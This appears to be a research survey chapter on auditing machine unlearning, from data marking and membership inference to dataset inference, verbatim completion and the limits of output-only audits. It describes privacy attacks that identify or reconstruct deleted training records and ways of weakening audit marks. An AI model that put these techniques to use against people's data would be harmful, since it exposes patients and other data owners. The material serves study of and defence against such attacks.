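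Across six datasets and six network designs, MembershipTracker detected on average 100% of the users whose images had been used, with no false positives. Chen and Pattabiraman also tested it on the full ImageNet collection. For comparison, they ran LiRA with 128 shadow models on unmarked CIFAR-100 images, where it detected 27% of training images at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The paired-image method performed considerably worse when they tested it with similarly few marked images.

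The results are impressive, but the absence of false positives was only measured, whereas the coin toss provides a proven limit on them. The design also assumes that users will accept visible distortion, which a hospital may not. Because the marks make the model memorise the images more strongly, they probably also make those images easier for anyone else with a copy to identify.

### What marks cost

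Marks work only if the owner places them before training. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) object in *TAPE* that users seldom know in advance which records they will want removed. Someone who finds out that a model was trained on their unmarked photographs can't use any of these methods on that model.

Marking also changes the data, which matters more for a heart scan than for an ordinary photograph. In Athena's main setting, the departing hospital would have had to assign false diagnoses to half of its scans. Fewer might be enough, since in one handwriting test the formula gave a false-clearance rate of $4 \times 10^{-8}$ for a single user with 100 marked images. But even 100 deliberate misdiagnoses are hard to justify in a medical classifier, and anyone who learned the trigger could make the model return the wrong condition. Paired versions avoid false labels, but someone would still have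 to check that the faint pattern does not hide or imitate a symptom. The experiments with Athena and with paired versions used photographs, handwriting and text, not medical scans.

A provider can also weaken the marks. In tests by Huang, Gong and Reiter, early stopping and noisy training both reduced detection, but only with a large loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the noise that nearly defeated the audit in its harder settings cut accuracy from 74% to 64%. *Anytime-Valid Detection of Unauthorized Data Use in Authentication and Machine Learning Systems* (Huang, 2026) presents AcidWash, which cleans marked training data to weaken detection while keeping the model useful.

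Finally, an audit of marked records may not apply to unmarked ones. Wang and colleagues ran an approximate unlearning method on a digit classifier. When the model's response to the trigger had fallen to 0%, it still classified about 80% of the unmarked deleted digits correctly. The researchers conclude that the loss of the trigger response does not show whether the unmarked records were removed. The concern is reasonable, but this experiment supports it only weakly, because accuracy on new digits was also about 80%. A model that had never seen the deleted digits would probably do about as well on them.

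### Comparing answers before and after

An owner who has not marked any data can still save the model's answers before requesting removal. The small model from the discussion of exact deletion shows what to look for. It predicts $y$ as $wx$, and deleting the record $(3,7)$ changes $w$ from 2.07 to 1.6. The table gives its error on each record before and after the deletion.

| Record | Error before | Error after |
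|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| (2, 3) | 1.14 | 0.20 |
| (3, 7), deleted | 0.79 | 2.20 |

The error rises most on the deleted record, because the model is no longer trained to fit it. Comparing each record's error before and after the deletion makes it matter much less that some records are easier to fit than others.

The owner still doesn't know how large the change should be. In *Dual-View Inference Attack*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) deleted 5% of the training images from several classifiers, which had all classified those images perfectly before. On house numbers, one network's accuracy on the deleted images fell to 88.9% after full retraining but only to 96.7% after backward training on them. On CIFAR-10, the same kind of network fell to 73.3% after retraining and to 60.4% after backward training. Backward training therefore changed the network too little in the first case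 and too much in the second. An owner who saw only a drop from 100% could not tell which had happened.

The answers can also change for reasons unrelated to the removal, such as the provider adding data, adjusting settings or replacing the model. The owner can partly correct for this by also saving answers on similar records that the provider never had. If the model's confidence falls just as much on those records, the change probably isn't specific to the deleted data.

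### Reconstructing the deleted record

TAPE uses the same comparison but tries to reconstruct the deleted record from the changes. The reasoning is that if the changes contain enough information to do this, the provider must have removed that information from the model.

1. Before the removal, the user sends a set of their own records to the model and saves the probabilities.
2. After the removal, the user sends the same records again and subtracts the new probabilities from the old ones. For CIFAR-10, 250 images with ten classes give 2,500 differences.
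3. The user imitates removals by taking a copy of the original model and moving its parameters a small step in the direction that increases the penalty on one record. Repeating this for each record gives many examples of what a removal does to the outputs.
4. The user trains a second network, the reconstructor, to redraw the removed record from those differences.
5. The user gives the reconstructor the real differences and compares the picture it produces with the record that the provider was supposed to remove.

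The user needs probabilities from both versions of the model. Wang and colleagues describe this as black-box access, but the calculation in step 3 uses the model's parameters. They assume that the user can build a model of the same design, using an attack to discover its settings if necessary. They also assume that the user knows the unlearning method and that the provider does not forge its answers.

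Wang and colleagues compare images using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two images are identical apart from overall brightness. They also train a "verifier" to decide whether a reconstruction belongs to a deleted record. The table shows results for removing one image by retraining part of the model.

| Dataset | Similarity | Deleted images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.965 | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.974 | 98.8% |
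| CelebA (faces) | 0.977 | 97.6% |
| STL-10 (photographs) | 0.175 | 84.0% |

On CIFAR-10, an audit of 20 images took 113 seconds, compared with 673 seconds for a trigger-based method, whose total includes training the model.

The last column counts only images that the provider really removed, so a verifier that always answered "removed" would score 100%. On STL-10, the reconstructions hardly resembled the deleted images, yet the verifier still accepted 84% of them, which is a reason to doubt the score. A provider that did nothing would be easy to catch, because its model's answers would not change. It would be harder to catch a provider that updated its model for some other reason and presented the change as a removal, and the published score does not include a false-clearance rate for that case.

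TAPE also works less well as the number of deleted records grows, because their effects mix. Wang and colleagues tested removals of up to 100 images, while the departing hospital wants to remove almost 8,000, and both measures tended to fall as the number increased. The full method alters the records slightly before the provider unlearns them, to make the change easier to read. When an unaltered copy stayed in the training data and the alteration was small, it was difficult to tell from TAPE whether the provider had unlearned the altered version. An owner could face the same difficulty if another hospital also holds its scans.

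### What two versions of a model reveal

Anyone who has copies of the records and both versions of the classifier can make the same comparison as the owner. The patients for whom the classifier's confidence falls most are probably the ones who asked to have their data removed.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that exact deletion does not prevent this. Their attack did no better than chance with only the new model, but with both models it scored a deleted record higher than one that was not deleted in 89% to 98% of comparisons (an AUC of 0.89 to 0.98), depending on the dataset and on the network that supplied the image features. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified 11% to 36% of the deleted records. The researchers made these models overfit on purpose so that there would be something to leak, and a model that memorises less may leak less.

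Comparing the model before and after removal can also expose records that were not removed. Xue and colleagues had an attacker request the removal of some data and then compare the two versions to identify other records in the training set. After full retraining, the model's confidence changes less on records it still trains on than on records it has never seen. On an even mix of the two kinds of record from CIFAR-10, the attack was right 91% to 94% of the time, compared with 82% to 86% for a similar attack on either version alone. Training with enough noise to protect individual records brought the attack close to chance but lowered the models' accuracy by 33 to 43 percentage points.

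Taking the old model offline would not remove these risks, because an attacker may have saved its answers, just as an owner would for an audit. Returning only labels reduced the success of the attack on deleted records to near chance on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100, according to Bhattacharjee and colleagues. It would prevent the owner from measuring the changes in confidence that TAPE needs, though a test with secret triggers would still work.

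## Can removal be audited in a large language model?

Most of the audits described so far test a classifier that was trained on each record many times. A large language model is usually trained on its text about once, and that text runs to billions or trillions of tokens, so a single document leaves a much fainter trace. The strongest tests also require training comparable models, which an outside auditor cannot afford.

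Suppose the departing hospital had contributed discharge letters to a language model instead of heart scans to a classifier. It would want to know whether the model still behaves as if it had been trained on those letters.

### From one confidence to many probabilities

A classifier returns one confidence per scan. A language model assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it, so a letter of 500 tokens yields about 500 probabilities. Perplexity condenses them into one number. If $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ in a text of $N$ tokens, the perplexity is

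$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right).$$

Suppose a letter begins "The patient", and the model gives the next four words, "went home on Friday", probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. Their negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30. The average, 1.15, is the model's loss on these words, and the perplexity is $e^{1.15}$, or 3.16. A model that gave three possible words equal probability at each step would have a similar perplexity, 3.

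Training on a letter lowers its perplexity, but a letter full of stock phrases has a low perplexity anyway. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, compared five signals, four of which try to correct for this:

- Loss is the average above, with no correction.
- The reference signal subtracts another language model's loss on the same text.
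- The zlib signal divides the loss by the size of the text after compression, because repetitive text compresses well.
- The neighbourhood signal subtracts the average loss on slightly altered versions of the text.
- Min-K% averages over only the least probable tokens. With K at 25, the score in the example would be 2.30, from "Friday" alone.

All five need the probability of text that the auditor supplies, which the largest commercial services do not provide.

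### Early successes that came from dates

Shi and colleagues introduced Min-K% in 2023 together with WikiMIA, a benchmark in which Wikipedia text from before 2023 counts as training data and later text counts as unseen. Min-K% reached an AUC close to 0.7 on WikiMIA. AUC is the chance that a test ranks a random training text above a random unseen one, and guessing would give 0.5.

Duan and colleagues ran the five signals on the Pythia models, whose training data, the Pile, is public. The Pile includes a test set, drawn from the same sources and period, that the models never trained on. The table shows the AUC on Wikipedia articles for the 12-billion-parameter model, first when the unseen articles come from that test set and then when they were written from August 2023 onwards.

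| Signal | Unseen articles from the same period | Unseen articles from later |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.516 | 0.680 |
| Reference | 0.579 | 0.796 |
| zlib | 0.524 | 0.607 |
| Neighbourhood | 0.520 | 0.626 |
| Min-K% | 0.517 | 0.719 |

Both columns use the same model and training articles, so the improvement comes from the choice of unseen articles. A model whose Wikipedia text dates from before March 2020 assigns lower probability to later articles because they mention new events and use new terms. Of the seven kinds of text tested, only GitHub code gave an AUC above 0.6 with a matched test set. Duan and colleagues could not reproduce the earlier experiments exactly, so they do not claim that dates account for the whole difference.

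Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, found strong further evidence that Min-K% was detecting the age of WikiMIA's texts rather than whether the model had trained on them. They replaced the older texts with Wikipedia texts from the Pile's unseen portion, so that the model had trained on neither group, and Min-K% still scored 0.7. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, cite a similar finding by Das and colleagues, whose simple classifiers beat the published attacks on several benchmarks without using the target model.

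A hospital could easily make the same mistake by comparing the letters it had contributed with letters written after it left. A new drug or a new letter template could make the old letters look like training data, and the audit would raise a false alarm.

### Why a single text is hard to detect

Duan and colleagues tested several explanations for the near-chance results. On saved versions of the Pythia models, the attacks improved quickly early in training and then mostly got worse as the models were trained on more text. On other models trained for several passes over their data, the attacks improved with each extra pass.

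Another obstacle is that unseen texts often share wording with the training data. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in an unseen Wikipedia article appeared somewhere in the Pile, as did 76.9% of those in unseen GitHub code. When Duan and colleagues kept only unseen texts with at most 20% overlap, Min-K%'s AUC on medical papers rose from 0.512 to 0.792. But they warn against filtering a benchmark this way, because it selects unseen texts that are unusually different from the training data, as selecting texts with later dates also does.

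The signals are also sensitive to small edits. Duan and colleagues replaced one random token in each training text and set the reference signal to flag 10% of genuinely unseen texts. The signal flagged fewer than 1% of the edited ones. An owner whose file contains a scanning error that the training copy lacks could therefore get a false clearance.

These five signals are weaker than LiRA, which compares the target model with many models trained with and without the record. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) asked whether attacks had performed poorly because the signals were weak or because of the language models themselves. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters and ran LiRA with 128 reference models for each attack.

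LiRA clearly beat guessing, so the earlier failure was partly due to the attacks used. But when the models made a single pass through an amount of text suited to their size, the AUC never reached 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest. Repeated passes over the same text made the attack more accurate, with one model's AUC rising from 0.573 to 0.797 over ten passes. Verdicts on single texts were unstable. For many training texts, the chance of a correct verdict was close to 50%, and the verdict could depend on the order of the training data.

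No outside auditor could train 128 copies of a commercial model, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to what a hospital could expect.

### A language model and its twin

Banaei and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of how one document affects a model. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data, training order and intermediate versions of its OLMo 2 models. Banaei and colleagues reran the last 50 billion tokens of training for the one-billion-parameter model, but replaced 0.135% of the tokens with other documents. These came from 7,814 pairs of documents, nearly all real texts, matched on source, length and difficulty. The researchers inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random. The institute's own model, which was trained on the original text, serves as the comparison.

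The main results concern 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, with one document of each pair inserted once. Training on a document made its tokens about 2.2% more probable on average than training on its partner did. In the example above, that would lower the perplexity from 3.16 to 3.09. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs, so training did leave a trace. But the gain varied so much between documents that a test calibrated to flag 1% of unseen documents detected only 3.8% of the inserted ones, even with the twin for comparison.

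Pooling changes this. The last column of the table gives the number of matched pairs an auditor would need for an 80% chance of detecting that the model trained on a collection, with a 5% false-alarm rate.

| What the auditor compares with | AUC, one document | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (best single signal) | 0.566 | Not reported |
| A published earlier version of the model | 0.603 | 87 |
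| A model retrained with the data in another order | 0.745 | 14 |
| The exact twin | 0.767 | 13 |

A retrained model is almost as useful as the twin, which no real auditor would have. However, the retrained model in this experiment used the institute's exact data mixture, which an outsider would usually have to guess.

The experiment also measured how much training on one kind of text raises the probability of similar text the model never saw. Physics and computing papers from the arXiv repository made up about 90% of the inserted text, and arXiv papers that neither model had trained on became about 4.3% more probable, which is more than the 2.3% gained from training on a particular arXiv paper. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 unused arXiv papers with unused posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9%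 of the time. The same bias could cause a false alarm for a consortium that deleted one hospital's letters but kept thousands from other hospitals, and testing more letters would not help.

Some documents are much easier to detect. With a separate threshold for each source, the test caught 52% of StackExchange posts, which are short and often formulaic. Repetition also makes documents easier to detect. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the test caught about 6% of arXiv papers inserted once, 14% of those inserted twice, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times. The figures for repeated papers rest on only about 100 pairs each. A letter that the hospital's system had copied into several patient files would therefore be easier to audit than one that appeared once.

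A document's effect on the model faded as training continued on other text. After 12,000 to 16,000 further updates, or roughly 25 to 34 billion tokens, at most 19% of the initial effect was left. A provider that tries to unlearn by training further on the remaining data relies on this fading, and these figures suggest that it is slow. On average, 89% of the effect remained after the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. An audit of the finished chatbot could therefore still work even though the documents entered at an earlier stage.

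### Dataset inference

In 2024, Maini and colleagues adapted dataset inference to language models, pooling weak signals across a collection such as an author's chapters or a hospital's letters.

1. The owner gives a trusted arbiter the suspect texts and a held-out set of the same kind that the provider has never had. The arbiter splits each set into parts A and B.
2. The arbiter runs both A parts through the model and computes 52 membership signals for every text.
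3. A linear regression finds the weighting of the signals that best separates the suspect texts from the held-out ones.
4. The arbiter applies that weighting to the B parts and uses a t-test to check whether the suspect texts score differently.
5. The arbiter repeats this for ten random splits and combines the p-values.

The regression is used because no signal works on every kind of text. One signal, based on replacing words with synonyms, did well on philosophy papers but scored below 0.5 on medical abstracts.

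Maini and colleagues tested the method on all 20 parts of the Pile. With 1,000 texts and a p-value cut-off of 0.1, it detected the training data every time, often with p-values around $10^{-30}$. For more than half of the parts, about 100 texts were enough. It produced no false positives when the model had not been trained on either set.

The rule for combining p-values partly explains the absence of false alarms. It is

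$$p_{\text{combined}} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{10} (1 - p_i).$$

Ten p-values of 0.5 combine to 0.999, and even ten of 0.02 combine to 0.18. To get below the 0.1 cut-off, the arbiter needs a p-value of about 0.01 on every split. So the test is much stricter than its cut-off suggests, which protects providers but makes faint traces easier to miss.

In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to single documents and collections. They argue that membership inference works on language models only when the auditor tests multiple documents together, which fits the OLMo results.

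The weak point is the held-out set. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* tested the method on blog posts and reports that even small differences in topic and vocabulary between posts caused many false alarms. An owner could also deliberately supply held-out texts of a different kind to accuse an innocent provider.

The proposed remedy is to have a language model write the held-out texts in the style of the suspect ones. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested this on collections the size of a typical benchmark and found only 12 of 32 verdicts correct. The test missed nearly every collection the models had trained on, because the difference between real and synthetic text masked the membership signal. Training the generator on nearly the full collection made the synthetic text much harder to distinguish from the real text, but a hospital with a few hundred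 letters could not train such a generator.

Dataset inference also needs the model's loss, and Maini and colleagues assume that a court or regulator could compel the provider to give the arbiter access. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) describes CatShift, a method that needs only the text a model writes. The auditor fine-tunes the model on part of the suspect data and checks how much its answers change on the rest. They change more if the model had already trained on the data. The method requires the provider to offer fine-tuning and the auditor to hand over the letters it wants removed.

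### Can a membership test prove that a model trained on particular data?

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that it cannot, however good the attack becomes. To convince a judge, the owner has to show that the test would rarely accuse a provider who had not used the text. Let $D_0$ be the training data without the text $x$, $T$ the test's score, and $S$ the range of scores that leads to an accusation. The false-positive rate is

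$$\text{FPR} = P_{f \sim \text{Train}(D_0)}\left[T(f, x) \in S\right].$$

This is a probability over many models trained without $x$. The owner of a text used to train a commercial model doesn't know $D_0$ and cannot retrain the model even once.

Running the test on other unseen texts measures its false-positive rate on those control texts, which can differ from its rate for $x$. Suppose that half of all models trained without $x$ have a low loss on it, while all of them have a high loss on the control texts. A threshold between the low and high losses gives no false positives on the control texts, but the false-positive rate for $x$ is 50%.

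One of several replies is to compare texts published just before a model's cut-off date with texts published just after it, when style and topics have hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues answer that this works only for a narrow window of texts. Published cut-off dates can be wrong, and a provider that collected a website a year before the cut-off will not have the site's later texts, which the test relies on.

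Another reply is to use dataset inference with unpublished drafts. But a final version usually differs from its drafts, and publication changes the rest of the web. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have chosen Leo Osborne. A model that never trained on her books would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne", because it had trained on reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles about him.

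The OLMo experiment partly answers the objection. When the training recipe and data are public, an auditor can train at least a small model without the text. The objection still applies to closed models.

Private letters are a better case than novels, since nobody reviews or quotes them. The hospital could also have set aside a random sample of letters before contributing the rest, which would make the two sets comparable by design. Zhang and colleagues accept tests of this kind. If an owner picks a text at random from a set $X$ of candidates, and the choice influences nothing else in the training data, a model that never trained on the text has at most a $k/|X|$ chance of ranking it among the $k$ most probable candidates. For example, an owner could hide a random nine-digit code in an article and check whether the model ranks it in the top 1% of possible codes, with a false-positive rate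 of at most 1%. The coin toss between two versions of an image works the same way, with two candidates per record. In both tests, the limit applies only to false accusations, so a negative result cannot clear a provider.

### Reproducing a text is not proof of a retained copy

Zhang and colleagues also accept verbatim extraction as proof that a model was trained on a passage. If a short prompt makes the model reproduce a long, unpredictable passage, the match is unlikely to be chance. In a removal dispute, though, showing that the model learned the passage is not enough, because the provider may have deleted the owner's copy and trained on another copy.

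Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested how often a model can complete a passage verbatim after exact copies of it are removed from the training data. They trained language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text, then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion parameters did so for 151,598 passages. They deleted every exact copy of these 50-token passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch.

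The retrained models still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages word for word. Liu and colleagues searched the original training data for text similar to a random sample of these completed passages and found near-duplicates of every one, differing by perhaps a comma or a word. They then deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage. Models still completed about 1% of the passages after this, and most of those were patterns that a model can continue without having seen them, such as counting in Roman numerals.

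The experiment started from passages that a model had already memorised, so the 40% should not be read as a rate for ordinary documents. Models tend to memorise text that exists in many versions. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment on an OLMo model and found that many of the memorised passages were software licences and other boilerplate.

A provider could also produce the effect on purpose. Liu and colleagues took recent texts of about 1,000 characters that the models could not have seen. They made up to 2,000 damaged versions of each, for example by replacing every second token with a random one, and fine-tuned existing models on them. Even a model with half a billion parameters learned to complete a text from versions in which no two original tokens were adjacent, so searching the training data for exact matches would not have found the text.

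An owner who sees a model complete a deleted text needs to rule out two other explanations before accusing the provider. If a model that never had access to the text also completes it, the passage is probably predictable. If the text, or something close to it, is on other websites or in another hospital's files, the provider may have removed exactly what it was asked to remove. The best test passages are long, unpredictable and private, like the free-text notes in a single patient's letter. If the model completed those, it would be strong evidence that some copy remains.

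The meaning of the completion also depends on what the provider promised. A surviving copy from another source does not break a promise to delete the hospital's files. But if the provider promised that the model would no longer disclose the patient's history, the completion breaks that promise wherever the text came from.

A model that refuses or fails to complete a text may still have been trained on it. Hayes and colleagues examined the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be training data. The model had been trained on 713 of them, but they could not extract any of those 713 with meaningful probability. The easiest to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

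### Measuring forgetting when a retrained model exists

Researchers who test unlearning methods can avoid many of these problems by training a second model without the data and comparing it with the unlearned one. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) provides a widely applicable test case for this, built from 200 invented authors, each with 20 questions and answers written by GPT-4. Because the authors do not exist, a model can have learned about them only from this dataset. The researchers fine-tuned language models on all 200 authors and then tried to make the models forget 2, 10 or 20 of them.

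For each question about a forgotten author, the test computes a truth ratio. Let $\tilde{a}$ be a rewording of the correct answer, $\hat{a}_1, \dots, \hat{a}_5$ five wrong answers in the same format, and $|a|$ the number of tokens in an answer. Then

$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} P(\hat{a}_j \mid q)^{1/|\hat{a}_j|}}{P(\tilde{a} \mid q)^{1/|\tilde{a}|}}.$$

Each term in the ratio is the inverse of an answer's perplexity. For example, one invented author, Carmen Montenegro, writes historical fiction. If a reworded version of that fact scores 0.6 and wrong answers such as "romance" average 0.3, the ratio is 0.5. If all the answers score about 0.4, the ratio is 1, and the model does not favor the correct answer. The correct answer is reworded because fine-tuning raises the probability of the exact sentence it used, and a model could lose that sentence while keeping the fact.

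The test then uses the K-S distance to compare the truth ratios of the unlearned model with those of a model fine-tuned without the forgotten authors. The p-value is the score for forgetting, and higher is better. It was about $2 \times 10^{-19}$ when the test compared a model that had trained on the forgotten authors with one that had not.

None of the four unlearning methods in the original experiments worked well. With two authors to forget, no method reached a p-value of 0.05, even after twice the usual number of passes. With more authors, some methods scored well, but the models became unusable, and some wrote gibberish.

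A high p-value is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on the number of questions. By Smirnov's formula, a K-S distance has to reach about 0.30 to be significant at 5% with 2 authors and 40 questions, but only about 0.10 with 20 authors and 400 questions. An unlearned model at a distance of 0.2 from the retrained one would therefore pass the test with 40 questions and fail it with 400.

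An outside auditor has no retrained model to compare against. Fine-tuning on 4,000 short answers takes two graphics processors, but an outside auditor cannot feasibly repeat the original training of a commercial model. A retrained model supplied by the provider would not settle the matter either. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) argues that even full retraining cannot demonstrate unlearning to an outside observer unless the system was built to produce evidence of it. Auditors who see only text can still question the model in different ways, and *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Knowledge?* uses five such prompting methods to test six unlearning algorithms. These methods can reveal knowledge that remains, but without a retrained model, auditors cannot establish how much of it the model would have had without the removed data.

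### U-LiRA+

*Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a different reason to distrust good audit results. Auditors usually pick texts at random, have the provider's method unlearn half of them, and check whether they can tell that half from texts the model never saw. With ordinary sentences, a model often does equally well on both sets before any unlearning, because it generalises from similar text. If the auditors could not have told the sets apart at the start, the method will pass whatever it does.

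The U-LiRA+ test uses texts with labels that a model can predict only if it was trained on them. For a model that classifies reviews as positive or negative, the auditor labels a sentence such as "I love this movie so much!" as negative.

1. The auditor mislabels a set of texts, adds a random half of them to the training data, and trains a model.
2. The unlearning method removes that half.
3. The auditor compares the tested model with shadow models on each text, as in U-LiRA.

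After unlearning, the test identified more than 70% of the removed texts, with an error rate below 0.1%. The older audits had greatly overestimated how well the unlearning methods worked.

Mislabelled texts are a deliberate worst case. A routine discharge letter probably leaves less trace in a model, though a letter about a very unusual patient might leave as much. Like U-LiRA, the test evaluates an unlearning method rather than a deployed model, so the hospital could not run it on the consortium's finished model.

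Du and colleagues could also reconstruct removed texts with more than 80% accuracy by using the model's parameters from before and after unlearning. If a model's parameters are public, anyone who kept the old version could try the same attack.

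## What can a model's outputs not prove, and what other evidence could?

A model that outputs only the average of its training data returns 8 when trained on the records 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12. If the owner of the record 8 asks for its removal and the provider recalculates from the other four, the average is still 8. A provider that ignored the request would publish the same number. The average is the model's only parameter, so even an auditor with full access to the model could not tell whether the record had been removed.

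Removing 12 instead would lower the average to 7. An auditor who knew the other records would then easily catch a provider that still published 8.

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, made a similar argument about neural networks, whose training also relies on averages. Each training step applies the average of the adjustments that the records in a batch would make on their own, and two batches with different records can have almost the same average. If, for every step that used a certain scan, some batch without the scan would have produced almost the same adjustment, the finished model could have come from a dataset that never contained the scan. Under a definition of removal based only on parameters, the scan would then count as removed even if the provider had done nothing. Thudi and colleagues conclude that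 a claim of removal is about the process that produced a model, so an auditor has to examine that process.

They support this with a proof about large batches. If the adjustments from single records have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average over a batch of $b$ records has a standard deviation of only $\sigma/\sqrt{b}$. The chance that a batch's adjustment is more than $\varepsilon$ away from the overall average is at most

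$$\frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $\sigma = 1$, $b = 10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, that is 4%. As batches grow without limit, the chance approaches zero, and any two datasets drawn from the same source could almost certainly have produced the same training run to within any chosen tolerance. The proof guarantees much less for batches of realistic size. A 96% guarantee for one step shrinks to $0.96^{100}$, or 1.7%, over 100 steps.

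Thudi and colleagues also tested single training steps of a small network on MNIST. For steps that had used a chosen image, they found batches without it that led to almost the same parameters. With batches of 1,000 images, the distance between the parameters was about $10^{-6}$. It stayed below $10^{-4}$ when they drew the batches from only 1,000 of the 60,000 images. They call these initial results. The low learning rate made the steps themselves small, so a small distance is weaker evidence than it seems.

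By this argument, examining the finished model alone cannot prove that data were removed. The argument also applies to certified unlearning, because the auditor still needs evidence that the provider ran the certified procedure. However, an auditor can find strong evidence that data remain in a model, for example with secret triggers or the coin-toss test.

The argument also matters less to owners who are worried about exposure. If a model could just as easily have come from other people's scans, it probably reveals little about any one patient. But an owner who wants the provider to stop using the scan still has no proof that it has stopped.

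### Identical answers from different models

In the averaging example, two different histories lead to the same model. An auditor who sees only outputs may also be unable to tell two different models apart, because they can give the same answers.

A model can still contain what was learned from deleted data even if its outputs match those of a model retrained without that data. Suppose the retrained model computes a hidden value of 3 for a scan and doubles it to output 6. A second model computes the same 3 and also a 7, which comes from the original model that trained on the deleted data. It multiplies the 3 by 2 and the 7 by 0, so it also outputs 6. If the same holds for every input, no query can distinguish the two models.

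Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved a general version of this in December 2026. For any model, they can construct another that gives the same outputs on every input but also contains all the features from the original model's last hidden layer. Any score computed from outputs must be the same for both models, however many queries it uses. Such scores include accuracy on the deleted records, the success rate of U-LiRA and the distance from a retrained model's answers.

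The proof applies only to types of model that can hold extra, unused features, which excludes linear models whose features the auditor already knows. For example, a model that predicts $y$ as $wx$ has one parameter, $w$, and a single query with $x = 1$ reveals it. With 1,024 known features, 1,024 linearly independent queries reveal all of a linear model's parameters.

The proof also shows only that such a model can exist, not that ordinary unlearning produces one. The experiments on forgetting the digit 3 suggest that something similar happens in practice. Almost all of the 14 methods cut the network's accuracy on 3s to 0.6% or less, but none of the heuristic methods matched the retrained networks on every measurement of the hidden layers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not test language models.

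Hidden remnants of the training data cannot affect a model's answers while their weights are zero, but they matter if someone obtains the parameters or if further training brings them back into use. A provider also controls the answers an auditor receives, so a dishonest provider could pass an output test without having removed the data.

### What an audit can reveal about other people

An output test that works may still expose people who never asked for removal. *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost* (Tang, Joshi and Kundu, 2026) studies a provider that may not fully remove the data and an auditor who follows the rules but is curious about the remaining data. It describes this as two games, and the auditor uses the same answers from the model in both.

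In the compliance game, the provider has either completed the unlearning or stopped partway, and the auditor has to decide which. The fraction of the update that the provider carried out is $\eta$. In the earlier example, where deleting a record changes $w$ from 2.07 to 1.6, a provider with $\eta = 0.5$ would stop at 1.84. The auditor's error rates are $\alpha$, the chance of a false clearance, and $\alpha'$, the chance of a false alarm.

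In the curiosity game, the auditor tries to work out whether a particular person's record is among the data the provider kept. The auditor's advantage, $\beta$, is 0 if the answers do not help at all and 1 if they settle the question.

Tang and colleagues prove that, for models with a convex training penalty,

$$\beta \ge \min(\kappa, 1)\,(1 - \alpha - \alpha') - \text{error terms}.$$

The factor $\kappa$ connects the two games:

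$$\kappa = \frac{|\rho|}{1-\eta} \times \frac{\text{influence of the retained record}}{\text{combined influence of the deleted records}}.$$

Here $\rho$ measures how closely the retained record's effect on the parameters lines up with the combined effect of the deleted ones. It is 0 if the effects are unrelated and 1 or −1 if they lie along the same line.

For example, suppose the departing hospital's scans include many cases of a rare heart condition, and a patient at another hospital has the same condition. A query sensitive to the removal of those scans will probably also be sensitive to whether that patient is in the data. If $\kappa$ is 0.2 and both of the auditor's error rates are 5%, then $\beta$ is at least 0.18, ignoring the error terms. If the patient had an even chance of being in the data, the auditor could guess correctly whether they were 59% of the time instead of 50%.

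A query-only audit of a convex model therefore cannot reliably catch incomplete unlearning without revealing something about who remains in the data. The people at risk are those whose records resemble the deleted ones. In simulations, most retained records had a $\rho$ close to 0, but a few had a high $\kappa$. Larger deletions exposed individuals less, because $\kappa$ was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of deleted records. By that rule, deleting 10,000 records instead of 100 would cut $\kappa$ by a factor of ten.

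The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The provider uses the one-step curvature correction from certified removal, or part of it.
- The auditor knows the deleted records and can obtain similar data, but sees only probabilities with some random noise added.
- The auditor chooses queries without tailoring them to the person whose membership is in question.

Tang and colleagues defend the last assumption by pointing out that an auditor would already need to know the retained records to avoid sensitive queries. That is true when the auditor is a hospital, but a regulator with access to the training data might be able to design safer queries.

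The error terms are also a reason for caution. They vanish as the training set grows, if the number of queries and the noise stay fixed. But by the same formulas, a fixed number of deletions then changes the answers less, which makes the audit harder. The theorem is therefore more useful as evidence that the two risks are linked than for calculating the leak from a particular model. In the simulations with simple classifiers, the measured leak was consistently larger than the theoretical minimum.

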